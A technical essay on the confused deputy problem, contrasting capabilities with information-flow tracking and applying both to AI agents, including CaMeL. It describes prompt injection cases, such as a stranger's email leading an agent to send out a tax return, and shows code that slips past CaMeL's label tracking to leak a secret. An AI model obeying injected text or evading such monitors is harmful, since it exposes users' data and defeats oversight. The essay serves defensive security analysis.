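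Karp also listed things that people had wrongly described to him as confused deputies, and wrote that many of the people he works with on AI agent safety share these misunderstandings. One is a script that runs with an administrator's powers and fails to clean up its input. Another is a cloud service that acts for customers by impersonating them, which Karp blames on designs that offer no other way to delegate. He thinks the underlying mistake is assuming that the deputy has a bug, which leads people to recommend that it check its input or look up the requester's permissions. He objects that in many settings a deputy that knew those permissions would violate policy, or even American medical privacy law.

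Amazon's cloud division defines "confused deputy" more narrowly, as John Kemp explained in *Relevant to the recent thread*, a thread begun by Karp (2025). Its definition concerns one customer's account getting access to another's. Amazon's fix is a secret that the two accounts share and include in each request. Kemp expected people to discuss that specific problem and its fix while ignoring the underlying design error.

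Taken literally, Karp's definition is too broad. When Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed new names for permission and authority, Karp replied with the example of a web server that has permission to read the file containing a home page. A visitor lacks that permission but can ask for the page by its address, and the server will show it to him. The server is using its permissions on a resource that someone else designated, so it fits the definition even though it is doing its job. Miller's description in the same thread handles this case better. He calls the confused deputy one of many forms of excess authority, in which a participant gets more authority than was intended. The owner of a home page intends visitors to see it, whereas nobody at Tymshare intended users to overwrite BILL. On this view, one can't identify a confused deputy from a list of permissions without also knowing what somebody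 intended.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) counts a deputy as confused, regardless of intention, if it has a privilege the user lacks and exercises it as a consequence of the user's request. By that standard, the compiler was a confused deputy every time it saved its statistics, since the user's running it caused it to write to STAT, where he had no right to write.

Writers on AI agents also differ over whose permissions matter. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent reaching something that its own user may not, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent uses its access to the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as an attacker's text manipulating an agent into using legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. If a stranger's email gets an agent to send out its user's tax return, only the second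 of these definitions applies, because the user is allowed to open the return. Karp's definition also applies, provided the email names the file.

The email case also reverses who asked whom. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) imagined Alice asking Bob's service which of her files to update, and Bob maliciously naming the wrong one. Karp thought this was essentially Hardy's problem. Gernot Heiser instead called Bob a "malicious trustee", because Alice had chosen to rely on him. Mike Stay matched Alice with the compiler and Bob with its user, which makes Alice Bob's deputy. An AI agent that fetches a message and follows its instructions is in Alice's position, and Stay's reading seems the most useful for such an agent. Stay also pointed out that if Alice gives Bob capabilities for certain files, he can't direct her to any others, but he can still pick the wrong one of those unless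 something checks his choice.

### When the capability is right and the result is wrong

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They then proved that capabilities do not guarantee that a program is free from these attacks.

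They work with a very small programming language. Each storage location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's level of authority. A program runs in stages, and the attacker may put any code he likes into one of them, at his own low level. Write v(c) for the value left in a protected location when the attacker's code is c and the program finishes. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every such location and every c, at least one of these holds:

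- v(c) = v(c′) for any other attacker code c′ with which the program finishes, so the attacker has no control over the value.
- Some code of the attacker's, running alone, could have left v(c) there, so he had no need of a deputy.

A compiler that writes to whatever file the user names fails this test under access lists. The user can't write to the billing file himself, but he can name it as the output file and control what ends up there through the program he compiles. Under capabilities the same compiler passes, because the user can only supply a capability that he holds.

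In the counterexample, a trusted program holds a capability for a protected location and copies into it whatever it finds in another location that the attacker can write to. If the attacker stores 42 there, the protected location ends up holding 42. He controls a value that he could not have written directly, even though the program used the right capability on the right location. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile input to a database that it has permission to change.

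They also tried tracking provenance by labeling each value with the least trusted source that influenced it. The system refuses to write a value to a location whose owner ranks above the value's label. One version tracks only direct influence, such as copying. The full version also tracks influence through conditions. When a program enters an "if" or a loop, everything it does inside takes on the condition's label. The table shows how each method handles four attacks.

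| What the attacker controls | Capabilities | Direct influence tracked | All influence tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location, by supplying a reference to it | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| The value that goes into a fixed location | not blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A yes-or-no condition that decides between two fixed values | not blocked | not blocked | blocked |
| The value, when the program finds a protected capability in storage the attacker can write | not blocked | blocked | blocked |

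Only the top row is clearly a confused deputy in Karp's sense. When the attacker supplies 42, the program's author has chosen the location, so nobody else designated it. Rajani and colleagues call this "implicit" designation, which stretches the word. A defender of capabilities could accept every theorem in the paper and say that the remaining attacks are a different problem. They would still be a problem, because the attacker has changed protected data he had no right to change.

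Rajani and colleagues' definition also needs an exception, because users often have legitimate influence over files they may not write. At Tymshare, for example, the programs that users compiled determined the statistics in STAT. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a stage as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf, and exclude endorsed stages from the test. Someone must still judge by other means whether the endorsed code is safe.

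They can prove safety with capabilities alone only if the trusted code outside endorsed stages contains no capability for a protected location and the program's memory starts without one. They say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler holds a capability for STAT, so it could qualify only if its statistics code ran as a separate, endorsed stage.

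Full tracking needs no such restrictions. It enforces a form of information-flow integrity, a standard property under which less trusted data can't affect more trusted data, and this rules out confused deputy attacks. Integrity is stricter than freedom from these attacks, because a program that copies less trusted data into a trusted location violates integrity even when there is no attacker and thus no confused deputy. So full tracking also stops some harmless programs.

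Capability researchers had a 26-message thread under the paper's title on *cap-talk* in autumn 2026, and some had already accepted a related limit. In July, Karp asked in *Confused deputy* (2026) whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. William Leslie answered that it can, because a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose among them. Miller said that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources, but that many normal deputies don't meet this severe restriction. He thought most of them were safe anyway.

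The program that copies 42 is safe by Miller's condition, because it designates its locations only through capabilities, but unsafe by the formal standard of Rajani and colleagues. Both can be right, because Miller's condition is about who chooses the resource and the formal standard is about who controls its contents.

Miller's rule of thumb is to look for "rights amplification", where a program combines two things, such as a sealed box and the tool that opens it, to get authority that neither gives alone. In an earlier thread Karp started on testing for confused deputies, Lemmer Webber gave the example of a bot that posts joke versions of blog posts. The blog's owner lets the bot unseal every post, including private ones. A reader who can't open a private post points the bot at it, and the bot sends him a copy with the capital letters scrambled. Miller agreed that rights amplification makes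 confused deputies possible, but thought they were unlikely to arise by accident.

### An agent that reads a stranger's email

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize the day's messages. The agent is a language model with tools that let it read his mail, open his files and send messages. In one of the messages, a stranger has written an instruction to forward last year's tax return to a certain address, and the agent forwards it.

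The agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger has no access to the user's files, but he names one, and the agent opens it with the user's access. If the tools accept any file name and run with all the user's permissions, the system can't tell the request from one the user wanted. The cases differ in that the stranger supplies only text, so the agent has authority from more than one source only if someone besides the user, such as the company that runs it, has also given it access.

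A more important difference is that the compiler treated a file name only as a file name. A user could choose where the output went, but no name he typed could have made the compiler do a different job. A language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text, and may treat part of the message as a request, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a test by Yi and colleagues in which every model was vulnerable, partly because the models could not distinguish background information from instructions. More capable models were easier to attack through text. Newer models resist the known attacks much better. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no added defense resisted every attack in a selection of existing test cases, but 17.5% of attacks succeeded in newly generated test cases.

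If capabilities replace the file names, the agent holds one for the tax return, another for the inbox and a third for sending mail, and it must select one each time it acts. None of this authority is ambient, and the stranger holds none of the three capabilities. But the model selects which capability to use, and the stranger's text can influence that choice. An outsider can therefore make the agent use the wrong capability, which a user of Hardy's repaired compiler could not do. An agent that picks from a list of tools after reading a stranger's message closely resembles Leslie's deputy, which lets the client choose from a table.

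Capabilities still help by limiting the agent's authority. An agent that only summarizes messages can be given read access to the inbox and nothing else, so the worst the stranger can do is spoil the summary. But if the user asks the agent to look something up in the user's files and reply to the stranger, the agent needs access to the files and a way to write to the stranger, and the capability to write doesn't determine what the reply contains. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes capabilities tied to a purpose, proves that a monitor that checks only capabilities, and ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends, can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders.

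### CaMeL

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", a defense that does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL refines Simon Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools without reading untrusted data directly. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted data and returns values. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program, which an interpreter runs.

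Suppose the user asks the agent to send his accountant the document she requests in her latest message. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the message, has the quarantined model extract the document's name, opens the document and sends it to her. If the message also contains an order to delete the user's files, they aren't deleted, because the program has no step for that. But the message still determines which document is sent, and if somebody else wrote it, he could name one that the accountant should never see. An outsider would then be naming a file for the agent to open with the user's access, just as at Tymshare. To guard against this, CaMeL labels values with where they came from and who may read them, and a policy can use these labels to block a tool before it acts.

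Miller doubted that these labels deserved the name "capabilities". In *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a thread Karp started in 2025, Miller posted what he called a "brief cursory reaction" to a description of CaMeL. The labels sounded to him like taint tracking, which marks data from suspect sources and follows it through a program. He thought this could be very valuable when the model writing the code is fallible rather than malicious. But he didn't think it would give the hard guarantees that CaMeL's designers claimed, because a fallible programmer might, with some tiny probability, write anything a malicious one would. Full information-flow control could give such guarantees, though it would reject a great deal of correct code.

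If Miller is right about the labels, CaMeL adds roughly what Rajani and colleagues found missing from capabilities. Their provenance labels also record which sources influenced a value, and they too had to choose between low-overhead, partial tracking and full tracking that stops harmless programs. This connection is an inference, since their paper came out nine years before CaMeL and Miller does not mention it.

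CaMeL does track some influence through conditions. If a program sends an email only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, the email would reveal something about the balance, and CaMeL blocks it. Garby and colleagues show how a program can get around this. In essence, it does the following:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
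```

When the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and gets a "secret" label, so the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a branch that changes the variable runs, so `rich` keeps its "public" label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the recipient can tell whether the balance is above the threshold. The full tracking of Rajani and colleagues seems to avoid the equivalent problem for integrity, because each location has a fixed owner and the system stops a less trusted condition from changing a more trusted location.

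Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the tracked program, in the loop that reruns CaMeL's interpreter after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can repeat the attempt with small changes learns the secret one bit at a time.

They built an alternative that labels every value, and proved in the proof checker Lean that it enforces information-flow control, except for what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. A programmer can override a label only with an explicit "endorse" instruction, much like the endorsed stages of Rajani and colleagues. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness,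 a serious drawback because CaMeL needs them to refuse the wrong document in the accountant example.

The labels also have to stay with the data when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a group of agents that each ran CaMeL separately. In one task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and one of the sites contained an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else. Untrusted text like this could pass to another agent as part of a trusted request, and the receiving agent then planned its work around it. This is much the same loss of information that Close described for access lists. Every successful attack on the separate agents took this route. No attacks succeeded against a version that sent untrusted data between agents through a separate channel.

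In the newly generated cases of *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any defense tested, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, another defense, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of its tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about forty cases, so CaMeL's advantage in security may amount to two attacks. The gap in completed tasks is too large to attribute to the small number of cases. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in an email wants the sender's text to determine the amount and the payee, and a strict tracker has to refuse the payment until somebody endorses those details.
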